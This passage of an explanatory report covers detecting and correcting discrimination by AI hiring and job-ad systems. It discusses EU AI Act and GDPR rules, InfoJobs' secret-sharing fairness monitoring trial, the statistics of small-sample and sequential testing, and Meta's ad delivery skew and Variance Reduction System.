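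Discrimination can count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. According to Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, the vendor must report a serious incident immediately after establishing that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. This rule works better for a robot that injures someone than for a hiring model, which usually produces a gap in selection rates that could be due to chance or that the employer might be able to justify. A vendor can therefore argue for months that it has not yet found a breach. The Commission consulted on draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025.

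If a model does not conform to the Act, the vendor must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, according to RGPD's *Article 20 Corrective actions and duty of information*. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall takes the model away from employers already using it. New York's audit law has no equivalent requirement. But Article 20 does not require anyone to rescore the applications of people the model has already rejected or offer them an interview, as the iTutorGroup settlement would if that company resumed hiring.

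### Using data on ethnicity and disability

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health (including disability) and sexual orientation. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so an employer can measure gaps by sex and age under the ordinary privacy rules. Guessing ethnicity from names would not avoid the prohibition, because the Court of Justice of the EU held in 2022 that it also covers data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact.

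A person can lift the prohibition by giving explicit consent, but only if that consent is freely given. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains why this seldom works in hiring. Applicants may fear that refusing to state their ethnicity will lose them the job, so European data-protection authorities doubt that consent given to an employer is valid. The paper proposes that applicants give the data to an independent organisation after they learn their result, and that the organisation and the employer calculate the gaps between groups on encrypted data.

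The original AI Act had an exception that allowed vendors of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. He and colleagues point out that it covered only the data for training, validating and testing a model, all of which happen before release. The Act therefore required vendors to monitor live results without letting them use the data that would show an ethnic gap.

The Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) correctly describes it as now covering the providers (vendors) and deployers (organisations that use the vendors' products) of all AI systems. However, the final text treats vendors and employers differently in a way that matters for monitoring.

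For vendors of high-risk systems, the exception still refers to the Act's rules on training, validation and test data. The Act defines test data as data for evaluating a system before release. A vendor could probably use last year's applications, along with the applicants' ethnicity, to test the next version of its model, but the text does not clearly allow the vendor to use the same data to monitor the version employers use now.

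Article 4a has no such limit for employers that use high-risk systems. They may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Parliament and Council explain that they extended the exception to employers because bias can also result from what employers do. The exception therefore appears to let employers use this data to monitor live results without applicants' consent. However, the article "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so employers have no specific duty to use the data this way. The main duty to monitor falls on the vendor, which has no clear permission to use the data.

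The employer must also show that other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate for the purpose. That should not be hard for disparate impact, since a paired-résumé test with invented applicants cannot detect it. The employer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, which protects applicants' privacy but also removes evidence that would help rejected applicants sue. The employer also may not let "other parties" access the data.

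The ban on sharing is the most serious obstacle, because many employers have too few applicants from a minority to learn anything alone. Suppose 40 disabled applicants and 400 others apply to an employer, and the model advances 20% of the disabled applicants and 30% of the rest. The margin of error on the gap of 10 percentage points is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 400) ≈ 13 points

so the gap could be chance. If 20 employers with similar results pooled them, the margin would fall to about 3 points and the gap would be unmistakable.

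The employers could probably do this without sharing anyone's personal data. Each would send the vendor four counts: how many disabled applicants and how many other applicants it had, and how many of each advanced. Group counts are not normally personal data, although very small ones can identify someone. The vendor should keep each employer's counts separate when it analyzes them all, because merging them can create or hide a gap, as in the New York example.

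Most employers would also want the vendor to do the calculation, since the applications are already on its computers. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data only on a client's instructions is not a "third party". Article 4a instead uses the phrase "other parties", which the Omnibus does not define. If a vendor that hosts the data counts as another party, an employer would have to build a separate system to use the exception. The Commission could settle this in its guidance on monitoring plans.

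Unlike the high-risk duties, Article 4a already applies, so employers could start measuring now. They still need applicants to answer the questions, and the exception does not require applicants to do so. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend EU data and privacy law was still pending in July. That proposal could change the rules again.

### When a repair needs a new assessment

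Before releasing a high-risk system, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the vendor did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

A vendor can avoid many repeat assessments by planning ahead. If it documents from the start that it will retrain its model every quarter, and specifies the data and the limits, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. Replacing the underlying language model is harder to plan for, because a vendor can predict that its supplier will retire a version but not how the next one will behave. In Eightfold's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for example, the newer version was slightly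 more accurate but had worse impact ratios. A plan that said only "we will upgrade when a better version is available" should not count as having foreseen that change in impact ratios.

It is also unclear whether a repair counts as a substantial modification. Suppose a vendor discovers that its model penalises career breaks and retrains it without information about them. The change improves compliance, but the definition covers any unplanned change by which compliance "is affected", which could include an improvement. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

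Even if a repair does require a new assessment, the delay should usually be modest. Vendors assess their own hiring models; among the uses listed in the annex, only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body. The vendor has to update its documentation, check the model again and sign a new declaration. In the meantime, it can disable the model and let recruiters read the applications. Much of this work is worth doing anyway, because a repair can also change how many candidates a model recommends, as Karvonen and Marks found.

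The exemption for older models is a stronger reason to put off a repair. Suppose a vendor released a model in 2027 and learns in 2029 that it disadvantages older applicants. The Act does not apply as long as the vendor leaves the design alone, but rebuilding the model to remove the bias may count as a significant change of design, which would make the monitoring plan, the documentation and the assessment mandatory. Discrimination law still gives the vendor's customers a reason to demand a repair, but they have to know about the bias first, and the exempt vendor has no duty under the Act to look for it. The Omnibus could have avoided this by letting models keep the exemption after changes that only reduce bias.

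The exemption will probably matter less for models built on another company's language model, because the vendor will have to replace the language model before long. The amended Act also requires the vendor and the language model's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply, and failure to do so is punishable by a fine. Such an agreement could give the vendor notice of a new version and time to compare it with the old one.

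An employer can also take on the vendor's duties without meaning to. If it uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, and the developer did not intend the chatbot for high-risk uses, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must assess and monitor it. The developer must normally help, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

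### What a rejected applicant can demand

Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, which will give European applicants information that Derek Mobley lacked. Under Article 86, an applicant rejected on the basis of such a system's output can ask for an explanation if she believes the decision harmed her fundamental rights. The employer must then describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not have to disclose how other applicants fared.

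The GDPR already gives people a right to a more detailed explanation. When a company makes an important decision about someone by automated means alone, that person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her unable to pay. The credit-checking company would not explain the result.

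The Court held that the company had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had actually used her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could tell her how much different data would have changed the result. A rejected job applicant, for example, might learn that she scored 68 against a cut-off of 70, and would have scored 74 without her career break.

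The company had also argued that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to refuse outright. A company that relies on trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the applicant may see. The ruling limits companies' use of the deliberate secrecy that Burrell described as one kind of opacity. If recruiters take a real part in the decision, however, the right may not apply, and applicants would have to rely on Article 86.

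An explanation of one score can point to a proxy, but it cannot show that women or disabled applicants do worse overall. EU law partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof. If an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate, but those facts are difficult for the applicant to get.

A German company rejected Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin born in 1961, without an interview, advertised a similar job soon afterwards and rejected her again. It did not dispute that she was qualified, but it would not say whom it had hired or why it had turned her down. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice ruled that EU law gave her no right to find out whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could treat the refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts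 that suggest discrimination. The German Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim the following year, so such a refusal is not always enough for an applicant to win.

In *Danfoss* (1989), employees could not tell how their company calculated their pay. The Court held that once a woman showed that women earned less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees, the company had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. By analogy, an employer that cannot explain its hiring model should have to prove that the model does not discriminate once an applicant shows a clear gap in selection rates. An applicant whose only evidence is their own rejection cannot show that gap.

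A national equality body, which enforces the right to non-discrimination, may be able to get the evidence for her. The Omnibus confirms that these public bodies can obtain documents that vendors and employers keep under the Act. They ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, which must request the documents from the company if necessary. If the documents are not enough to determine whether there was discrimination, the equality body can ask the regulator to organise a test of the model. These powers resemble those of the EEOC in the United States, and the body can use them even if no applicant has sued. But the documents will show an ethnic gap only if an employer has chosen to measure one.

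## InfoJobs: a monitoring system built and run on real applications

InfoJobs is a Spanish job board with more than 10 million candidates and 60,000 active companies, and its software ranks the people who apply for each job. In 2024 and 2025 its staff worked with computer scientists and lawyers on a way to monitor hiring for discrimination without showing the employer any applicant's ethnicity, religion or disability. A paper by He and colleagues, several of whom work at InfoJobs, describes the design and a trial on real applications. The calculations worked and needed little computing time. Deciding when a gap between groups is large enough to act on was much harder, and much of that difficulty is statistical.

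### How the protocol hides an applicant's answer

After someone applies for a job, the platform sends them to a web page that belongs to a trusted third party, such as a research centre or a charity. The page asks about characteristics such as ethnicity, age or disability, and the applicant can decline to answer. The platform gives the third party a code number instead of the applicant's name, so the answers can later be matched to the application.

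So that consent is freely given, He and colleagues want the third party to make this request only after applicants know their result, but the system in their technical description sends applicants to the page as soon as they apply. However, waiting can distort the figures because it lets the result influence who answers.

The third party turns each answer into a number and splits it in two, a technique called secret sharing. If code 2 stands for the applicant's ethnic group, the software picks a random number, known as a mask, and adds it to the code. With a mask of 17, the two shares are

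2 + 17 = 19 for the employer, and −17 for the third party.

The third party then deletes the original answer. The employer learns nothing from the share of 19, because any other code could also have produced it with a different mask. An applicant who declines gets the code −1, which a mask of 20 would also turn into 19, so the employer can't tell whether an applicant answered or what she said. The masks have to come from a very large range. If they never went above 20, the employer could infer from a share of 22 that the code was at least 2.

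To count the members of a group, the two organisations run a joint calculation that first turns each hidden code into a hidden 1 (in the group) or 0 (not in it). They can then add up their shares separately. With three applicants:

| Applicant | In the group? (nobody sees this) | Employer's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 18 | −17 |
| B | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| C | 1 | 31 | −30 |
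| Total | 2 | 54 | −52 |

When they combine their totals, they get 54 − 52 = 2, so both learn that two of the three applicants belong to the group, but not which two. To count how many group members advanced, the software multiplies each applicant's hidden 1 or 0 by 1 if the applicant advanced and by 0 if not, then adds the results in the same way.

This protects applicants only if the two organisations don't compare shares, since subtracting one from the other gives the answer (19 − 17). Applicants also have to trust the third party to delete what they told it. Group totals can also reveal a person's answer. If the number of disabled applicants on an employer's screen rises from three to four on a day when one person applied, the employer knows that person is disabled. A minimum group size and less frequent updates make this harder. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*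 (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system at LinkedIn that sets minimum population sizes partly to prevent this kind of inference.

### What the system measures at each stage

He and colleagues propose measures for three stages of hiring, because a gap can open at any of them.

| Stage | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A group's share of all applicants | Women are 40% of applicants |
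| How the model ranks them | The group's share of the top places, minus its share of applicants | Women hold 3 of the top 10 places: 30% − 40% = −10 points |
| How the model ranks them | The group's share of recruiters' attention | See below |
| Who advances | The group's selection rate | 8% of women get an interview |
| Who advances | The selection rate among qualified applicants only | 20% of qualified women get an interview |

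The attention measure gives more weight to applicants near the top of a list because recruiters look there more. One common formula gives the applicant at rank R a weight of 1 / log₂(R + 1), so the first four places have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. If two men hold the first two places and two women the next two, the women get 0.93 of a total of 2.56, or 36% of the attention, although they are half the applicants. An employer could instead base the weights on records of how far down the list its own recruiters read.

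A low share of women among applicants may come from where the employer advertised, so it is not evidence against the model. A poor ranking may do no harm if recruiters read every application. With figures for all three stages, an employer can see where the gap begins.

Comparing only qualified applicants, which seems the fairest measure, requires deciding who is qualified. InfoJobs can't have people label applicants by hand across thousands of jobs, so it would have to use a score from matching software, and that score may carry the bias the employer is looking for. Suppose 50 men and 50 women who could do a job well apply, and the software rates all 50 men as qualified but only 30 of the women. If the employer interviews half of each group rated as qualified, 25 men and 15 women, the measure shows a 50% interview rate for both sexes, even though only 30% of the women who could do the job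 got an interview. Data on job performance wouldn't fix this, because employers never see how rejected applicants would have done.

### What the trial established

The trial covered 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 people for 8,429 job offers between January and June 2024. The full calculation took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines, which is short enough to repeat every month, or even every night. Building the system took one data scientist about five months, with help from other data staff and a product manager. Most of the work went into joining InfoJobs' databases, preparing the figures in advance and designing the dashboard. In a separate test on invented applicants, the results of the encrypted and ordinary calculations differed by about a billionth.

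The trial left out the hardest parts of the problem. It used only age and sex, which candidates had volunteered and which European privacy law doesn't treat as specially protected data. Nobody has yet tried the system on ethnicity or disability, the characteristics that make the encryption necessary. InfoJobs also simulated the third party that would collect answers and hold shares, so the trial can't show how many applicants would respond or how well two organisations would run the system together. He and colleagues also don't report whether any group did worse than another.

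The dashboard also could not send useful automatic alerts, because nobody could agree on how large a gap should trigger one. European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and the same gap may be justified in one job and unlawful in another. He and colleagues let the user set the threshold, and they treat an alert as a sign of risk rather than a finding of discrimination. They found it harder to get recruiters, developers and sales staff to interpret the figures correctly than to calculate them.

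Their own example of how to read the dashboard illustrates the problem. A job offer has 39.39% women among its applicants, which they call "significantly higher" than the 35.09% average for similar jobs. If the offer had 211 applicants, the average in the trial, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 211) ≈ 6.6 points

and the difference of 4.3 points could easily be chance.

InfoJobs' customers still seem to want such figures. *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (Maddii, 2025) reports that Anna Via, InfoJobs' head of AI, told a panel in October 2025 that clients and the company's own sales and product teams were keen to measure fairness. Via warned against "implementation paralysis", in which a company waits for a perfect system and does nothing. That is a fair defence of starting with age and sex. InfoJobs built a second demonstrator, which changes the ranking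 algorithm to show how fairness adjustments affect the order of candidates.

LinkedIn has gone further with race. Its system runs in production on its American members, and the two parties are separate teams within the company. Only about 6% of those members have stated their race or ethnicity, so LinkedIn estimates it from surname and location. Each estimate is a set of probabilities, so one person might count as 0.7 of a black member and 0.3 of a white one. Osoba and colleagues, who are current or former LinkedIn staff, found no statistically significant gaps in two ranking systems, but they acknowledge that uncertain estimates make real gaps look smaller. They also report that testing software split between two parties cost at least ten times as much as testing an ordinary version. InfoJobs' simulation may have largely avoided that cost. Europeans could not simply copy LinkedIn's method,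 because EU law restricts the use of estimated ethnicity as well as stated ethnicity, and European countries have no shared set of ethnic categories like those in the US census.

### Why one job offer has too few applicants

An employer that wants to know whether its model discriminates in a particular vacancy will usually have too little data. Suppose the model advances 10% of men and 8% of women, an impact ratio of exactly 0.80. The number of applicants needed from each group is roughly

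n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists (its "power"). With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

so the employer needs about 6,400 applicants in total. The average offer in the InfoJobs trial had 211. If half were men and half women, the test would detect the gap only about 8% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm if there were no gap. To be reasonably sure of noticing anything in a vacancy of that size, the second group's selection rate would have to be about 1%.

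A finding of "no significant difference" in one vacancy therefore offers almost no reassurance. LinkedIn's method makes this worse because it reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than testing the gap directly. With 2,500 applicants in each group and selection rates of 10% and 8.2%, the 95% intervals run from 8.8% to 11.2% and from 7.1% to 9.3%. They overlap, so LinkedIn's method would report no disparity. But the gap is 1.8 points with a margin of error of 1.6, so a direct test would find it significant.

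### What pooling can and cannot fix

Combining vacancies with the same job title helps, but on average it still yields too few applications. InfoJobs' 8,429 vacancies fell under 558 job titles, which received an average of about 3,190 applications each over six months, half of what the employer in the example needs.

Pooling applications from the whole platform gives more than enough data, but an average over many employers can hide what any one of them does. For example, a platform might have nine small companies with 100 applicants each, where women's selection rate is ten points below men's, and one large company with 9,100 applicants and no gap. The average gap is 0.9 points if each applicant counts equally and 9 points if each company does. He and colleagues recommend reporting both averages. Neither will reveal the gaps if half the companies favour men and the other half favour women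 by the same amount, so someone also has to look at how the gaps vary between companies. Merging raw totals can also create or reverse a gap, as in the New York examples, so men and women should be compared within each vacancy before the results are combined.

Candidates in the trial also made an average of 2.6 applications each, and a model that underrates someone for one job will probably underrate them for the next. In the extreme case where each person got the same result every time, the 1.78 million applications would provide no more information than one application from each of the 688,000 candidates, and the true margin of error would be at least 1.6 times the calculated one. An employer can correct for this by calculating the margin from people instead of applications.

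Small groups are harder still, especially combinations such as older disabled women. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group can be so small that even the worst possible result would be inconclusive. If a model advances 10% of applicants overall, the chance that it rejects 28 equally good applicants in a row is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%. Under the usual 5% standard, an employer would need a 29th rejection before it could rule out chance.

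The standard formula for a confidence interval also fails with small groups. If none of five disabled applicants advances, the selection rate is 0% and the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the rate were certain. Wilson's method, one of the alternatives that He and colleagues suggest, gives a range from 0% to 43%, which much better reflects the uncertainty in a sample of five.

Some researchers deal with small groups by relaxing the standard for them. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a method by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population and requires the result to stay below a limit. If the limit is 0.01, a 3-percentage-point gap fails for a group that is half the applicants (0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015), but a 30-point gap passes for a group that is 2% of them (0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006). Weighting by group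 size makes the measure easier to estimate, but it would allow severe discrimination against small minorities.

For one of its tests, LinkedIn instead combined black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared that group with everyone else. The combined test is better at detecting a disadvantage that all three share, but could miss one that affects only Native Americans. For a small group, collecting results from many similar vacancies over a longer period is usually better than either shortcut, as long as the model stays the same throughout.

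### When the people who answer are not typical

More data doesn't help if the people who disclose their characteristics get different results from those who don't. In this example, 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and the model advances 10% of group A but 5% of group B. Half of group A answer the third party's questions, whether or not they advanced. In group B, 60% of those who advanced answer, but only 30% of those rejected do.

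| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 100 | 50 |
| Rejected | 900 | 950 |
| Advanced and answered | 50 | 30 |
| Rejected and answered | 450 | 285 |
| True selection rate | 10% | 5% |
| Measured selection rate | 10% | 9.5% |

The true impact ratio is 0.50, but the measured one is 0.95. With ten times as many applicants, the measured ratio would look more precise but still be wrong. If instead 30% of group B had answered regardless of their result, the group's measured rate would be correct, though the group would look smaller than it is.

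An employer can check for this problem without learning who answered, because the joint calculation can count responses separately for applicants who advanced and those the model rejected. In the example, 53% of those who advanced answered, compared with 40% of those rejected. That difference is a warning, but equal response rates wouldn't rule out the problem, since opposite patterns in the two groups could cancel out.

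Correcting the distortion is harder. If people with degrees are more likely to answer, an analyst can give more weight to the answers of people without them. But this works only if, among people with similar records, the decision to answer doesn't depend on their group. LinkedIn tried this kind of correction on the 6% of members who had stated their race. The corrected figures got the direction of the bias right, but Osoba and colleagues found its size hard to estimate accurately and rejected the method.

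The most cautious option from He and colleagues is to calculate the full range of possible results. In the table, 70 of the people who advanced and 1,115 of those rejected did not answer. If all of the 70 and none of the 1,115 belonged to group B, the group's selection rate would be 26%. If none of the 70 and all of the 1,115 did, it would be 2.1%. This range assumes nothing about the people who did not answer, but it is too wide to help an employer decide anything, so a high response rate matters more than any correction.

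Some evidence suggests that applicants might cooperate. In *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe, who rated different versions of such a scheme. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated research centres 77 on average as a place to store the data, non-profit organisations 73 and commercial companies 57. Splitting the data between two organisations raised the rating for privacy protection from 76 to 86. Non-white participants were more willing than white ones to accept basic protection (80 against 74), which somewhat eases the concern that minorities would refuse.

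Payment raised the average rating from 40 with no payment to 80 with a $5 gift card. But payment could undermine the claim that consent was freely given, and it appealed more to people under 45 than to older people, so it might change the mix of people who answer. The ratings also came from people who had signed up for paid surveys and were judging imaginary schemes, so InfoJobs can't use them to predict how many of its applicants would fill in a form the week after a rejection.

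### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A dashboard lets employers look at the figures as often as they like, and this creates a problem of its own. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no discrimination. If an employer tests each month's new applicants separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

and with weekly tests it is 93%. Testing a running total is less bad, because each total includes the previous one, but ten evenly spaced checks still raise the chance to about 19%. And a platform that tested all 8,429 offers once could expect around 420 false alarms even if its model treated everyone equally. Staff who receive that many will soon stop reading them.

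Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. They are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, not for whichever week looked worst (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026). *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update their estimate after every decision, with two kinds of error bound. One holds at any single moment, and the stronger one holds at all moments together. A dashboard that people watch continuously needs the stronger kind.

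Sequential tests solve the problem by allowing for repeated checks from the start. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, explain theirs as a game. A sceptic who thinks the model is unfair starts with $1. In each round she sees the result of one man and one woman, but first she stakes part of her money on the man doing better. With a stake of 12%, her money grows by 12% if only the man advances, shrinks by 12% if only the woman does, and otherwise stays the same. In symbols,

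new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(man's result − woman's result)]

where a result is 1 for advancing and 0 for rejection, and λ is the stake. A negative λ is a bet on the woman.

If the model advances men and women at the same rate, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of her wealth ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The employer can therefore check after every pair of applicants, raise an alarm at $20, and still have no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs. If the model is unfair, her wealth tends to grow exponentially. The method adjusts the stake as results come in, so she doesn't need to know beforehand which group is worse off.

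Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with two simpler approaches on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test sometimes caught an unfair model sooner, but only where its false alarm rate was above 50%. Halving the permitted error rate at every check controlled false alarms better but was slow, because by the sixth check it flags only results that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. The betting test was nearly always the fastest for a given rate of false alarms. None of the data came from hiring, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the field.

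A sequential test still needs a lot of data when the gap in selection rates is small, but it can stop early when the gap is large. With selection rates of 10% and 8%, a sceptic who already knew the best stake would need about 2,450 pairs of applicants on average to reach $20, and one who had to learn it would need more. At 10% and 2%, a sceptic who staked half her money each time would need only about 110 pairs, roughly as many as apply for an average InfoJobs offer.

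Many employers will want to ignore tiny gaps, and the test can include a tolerance for them. Detection then takes much longer when the true gap is only a little larger than the tolerance, because the time needed grows roughly with 1 / (gap − tolerance)². Detecting a three-point gap with a two-point tolerance takes about nine times as long as with no tolerance.

A platform monitoring all 8,429 offers at once would raise the alarm level from $20 to about $169,000 to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. Because the sceptic's wealth grows exponentially, reaching that level takes only about four times as many applicants as reaching $20.

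The test also works when the model changes partway through. Chugg and colleagues switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the betting test detected the change while limiting false alarms. However, it may miss a gap that opens for a few weeks and then closes. An employer that knows the vendor has installed a new version should start a new test, though each new test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

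### What a usable monitoring plan contains

The InfoJobs software supplies the calculations. A monitoring plan also has to settle who will do what with the results, preferably before anyone has seen them, because an employer that chooses its threshold afterwards can choose one that it passes. A plan for a company that hires sales staff all year might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Score, rank, cut-off, model version and result for every application; age, sex and other characteristics that applicants disclose; response rates for successful and rejected applicants |
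| Measures | Share of applicants, share of the top 20 places and selection rate, compared within each vacancy and then combined |
| Thresholds | Review if the combined impact ratio falls below 0.9; investigate formally if a sequential test with a one-point tolerance reaches its alarm level |
| Frequency | Sequential test after each vacancy closes; full review every quarter; new test with each version of the model |
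| Responsible person | Head of recruitment, with a named deputy and the authority to switch the model off |
| Response | Check the data within two days; find the stage where the gap begins within ten; meanwhile, recruiters read every application that the model would reject |

The numbers are illustrative, and a company with fewer applicants would need to combine more vacancies or wait longer. It should also write down the smallest gap it has a good chance of detecting in a year. If that gap is ten points, a year without alarms means very little, and the company would learn more from paired-résumé tests, for which it can invent as many applicants as it needs.

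The responsible person needs the authority to act as well as access to the dashboard. A recruiter who sees a gap may be unable to change the model, and a vendor's engineer who can change it may not know that the employer has raised the cut-off. The plan should therefore also name someone at the vendor who must respond within a fixed time.

Employers are most likely to leave the response vague, although it is the part that most needs planning. Maddii reports that Anna Gatzioura, a researcher on the project behind the InfoJobs system, warned the October 2025 panel that changes in a live system are hard to foresee and problems are hard to correct. An employer can make correction easier by keeping the previous version of the model ready to use and deciding in advance when to go back to it.

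The response also has to include the people the model has already rejected. Secret sharing prevents the employer from looking up which of them belong to the disadvantaged group, but the employer can still reach them by rescoring every stored application for the vacancy and contacting everyone who would now advance.

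## Meta's job advertisements: correcting a system while it runs

The InfoJobs system starts counting when someone applies, so it misses everyone who never heard about the job. Many employers advertise on Facebook and Instagram, where software selects which users see each advert. This software acts before anyone applies, so it is not a hiring model, but it can discriminate in a similar way. If it shows a job mainly to men, few women will apply, and a hiring model that selects those women at the same rate as men will have a perfect impact ratio.

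Meta, which owns both platforms, has also tried to correct the problem while its system is running. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, it built software that measures who has seen a housing advert so far and changes who sees it next. Meta later voluntarily extended the software to job adverts, but it had much less effect there in the one outside test.

### How a neutral advert reaches mostly men

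When a user opens Facebook, adverts compete for space on the screen in an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose a timber company bids $1 per click for a job advert, and Meta predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the advert is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the best rival advert is worth 1.5 cents for everybody, the job advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. No woman sees the job, even though the company never asked for men and the prediction may be accurate.

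Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, measured this by buying adverts for 11 kinds of job and giving them all the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, the actual audience was 90% male and 72% white for timber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% black for taxi driver jobs. They also ran one advert with different daily budgets. Its audience was more than 55% male on the smallest budgets and less than 45% male on the largest, apparently because other advertisers pay more to reach women.

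They also made the pictures in some adverts almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but a computer could still read the image. The adverts still went to different audiences. Users could not have caused that by reacting to the pictures, so Meta's software must have been sorting the adverts by their content.

A possible defence of these results is that more men than women are qualified for timber work, since US law lets employers consider qualifications. To rule this out, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of jobs that need the same qualifications at companies with different shares of men and women. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but about 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia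 and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. Facebook showed the job at the more male company to a larger share of men, which qualifications can't explain because both jobs needed the same ones. The researchers found no evidence of such a skew on LinkedIn.

Facebook's software may have learned that more women would rather deliver groceries than pizza, which might explain the difference in who saw each advert. But a woman who would have liked the Domino's job can't click on an advert she never sees, so the software gets no sign that its prediction about her was wrong. This is the same selective-labels problem at an earlier stage, when adverts are shown.

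### The Variance Reduction System

The US housing department filed a complaint about Facebook's housing adverts in August 2018. Meta denied wrongdoing but, under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). This correction began running in January 2023, almost four and a half years after the complaint.

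The VRS compares two audiences for each advert. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with more weight for people who see more adverts. The actual audience is the people who saw this one. The gap between them, which the settlement calls variance (it has nothing to do with the statistical term), is

½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of this advert's views|

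If women are 50% of the eligible audience but get 40% of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%, the share of views that would have to move from men to women to close the gap. The system takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race as black, Hispanic, white or other.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta staff, explains how the system narrows the gap. Before each auction, two small neural networks, one for sex and one for race, each output whether to raise the advert's bid for this user. Their inputs are the direction of the advert's current gap and a numerical summary of the user's activity. The system multiplies the bid by a fixed factor only if both outputs are to raise it. In the timber example, a factor of 1.6 would make the advert worth 1.6 cents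 for a woman, enough to beat the rival at 1.5. A stronger version of the system also lowers bids for users who would widen the gap.

The activity summary leaves out race and sex, and the networks are never given any individual's race or sex. In training, they get only the totals for a batch of views, with random noise added so that nobody can work out one person's race from a change in the count. The noise matters less as an advert runs, because after N batches the accumulated error has grown roughly as √N and the count as N, so the relative error shrinks roughly as 1/√N. But the system can work only because the remaining inputs partly reveal race, and a network that has learned which users will close a racial gap has in effect learned to recognise proxies for race.

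Timmaraju and colleagues first tested the stronger version in a simulation, where the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10% fell by 92% for sex and 68% for race. In a two-week trial on the live platforms, it fell by 76% and 54%. They attribute the smaller reductions to the infrastructure needed to run the system live and to a simulator that did not fully reproduce real auctions. A correction, like a hiring model, can thus perform worse after release than in testing.

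### What the targets required

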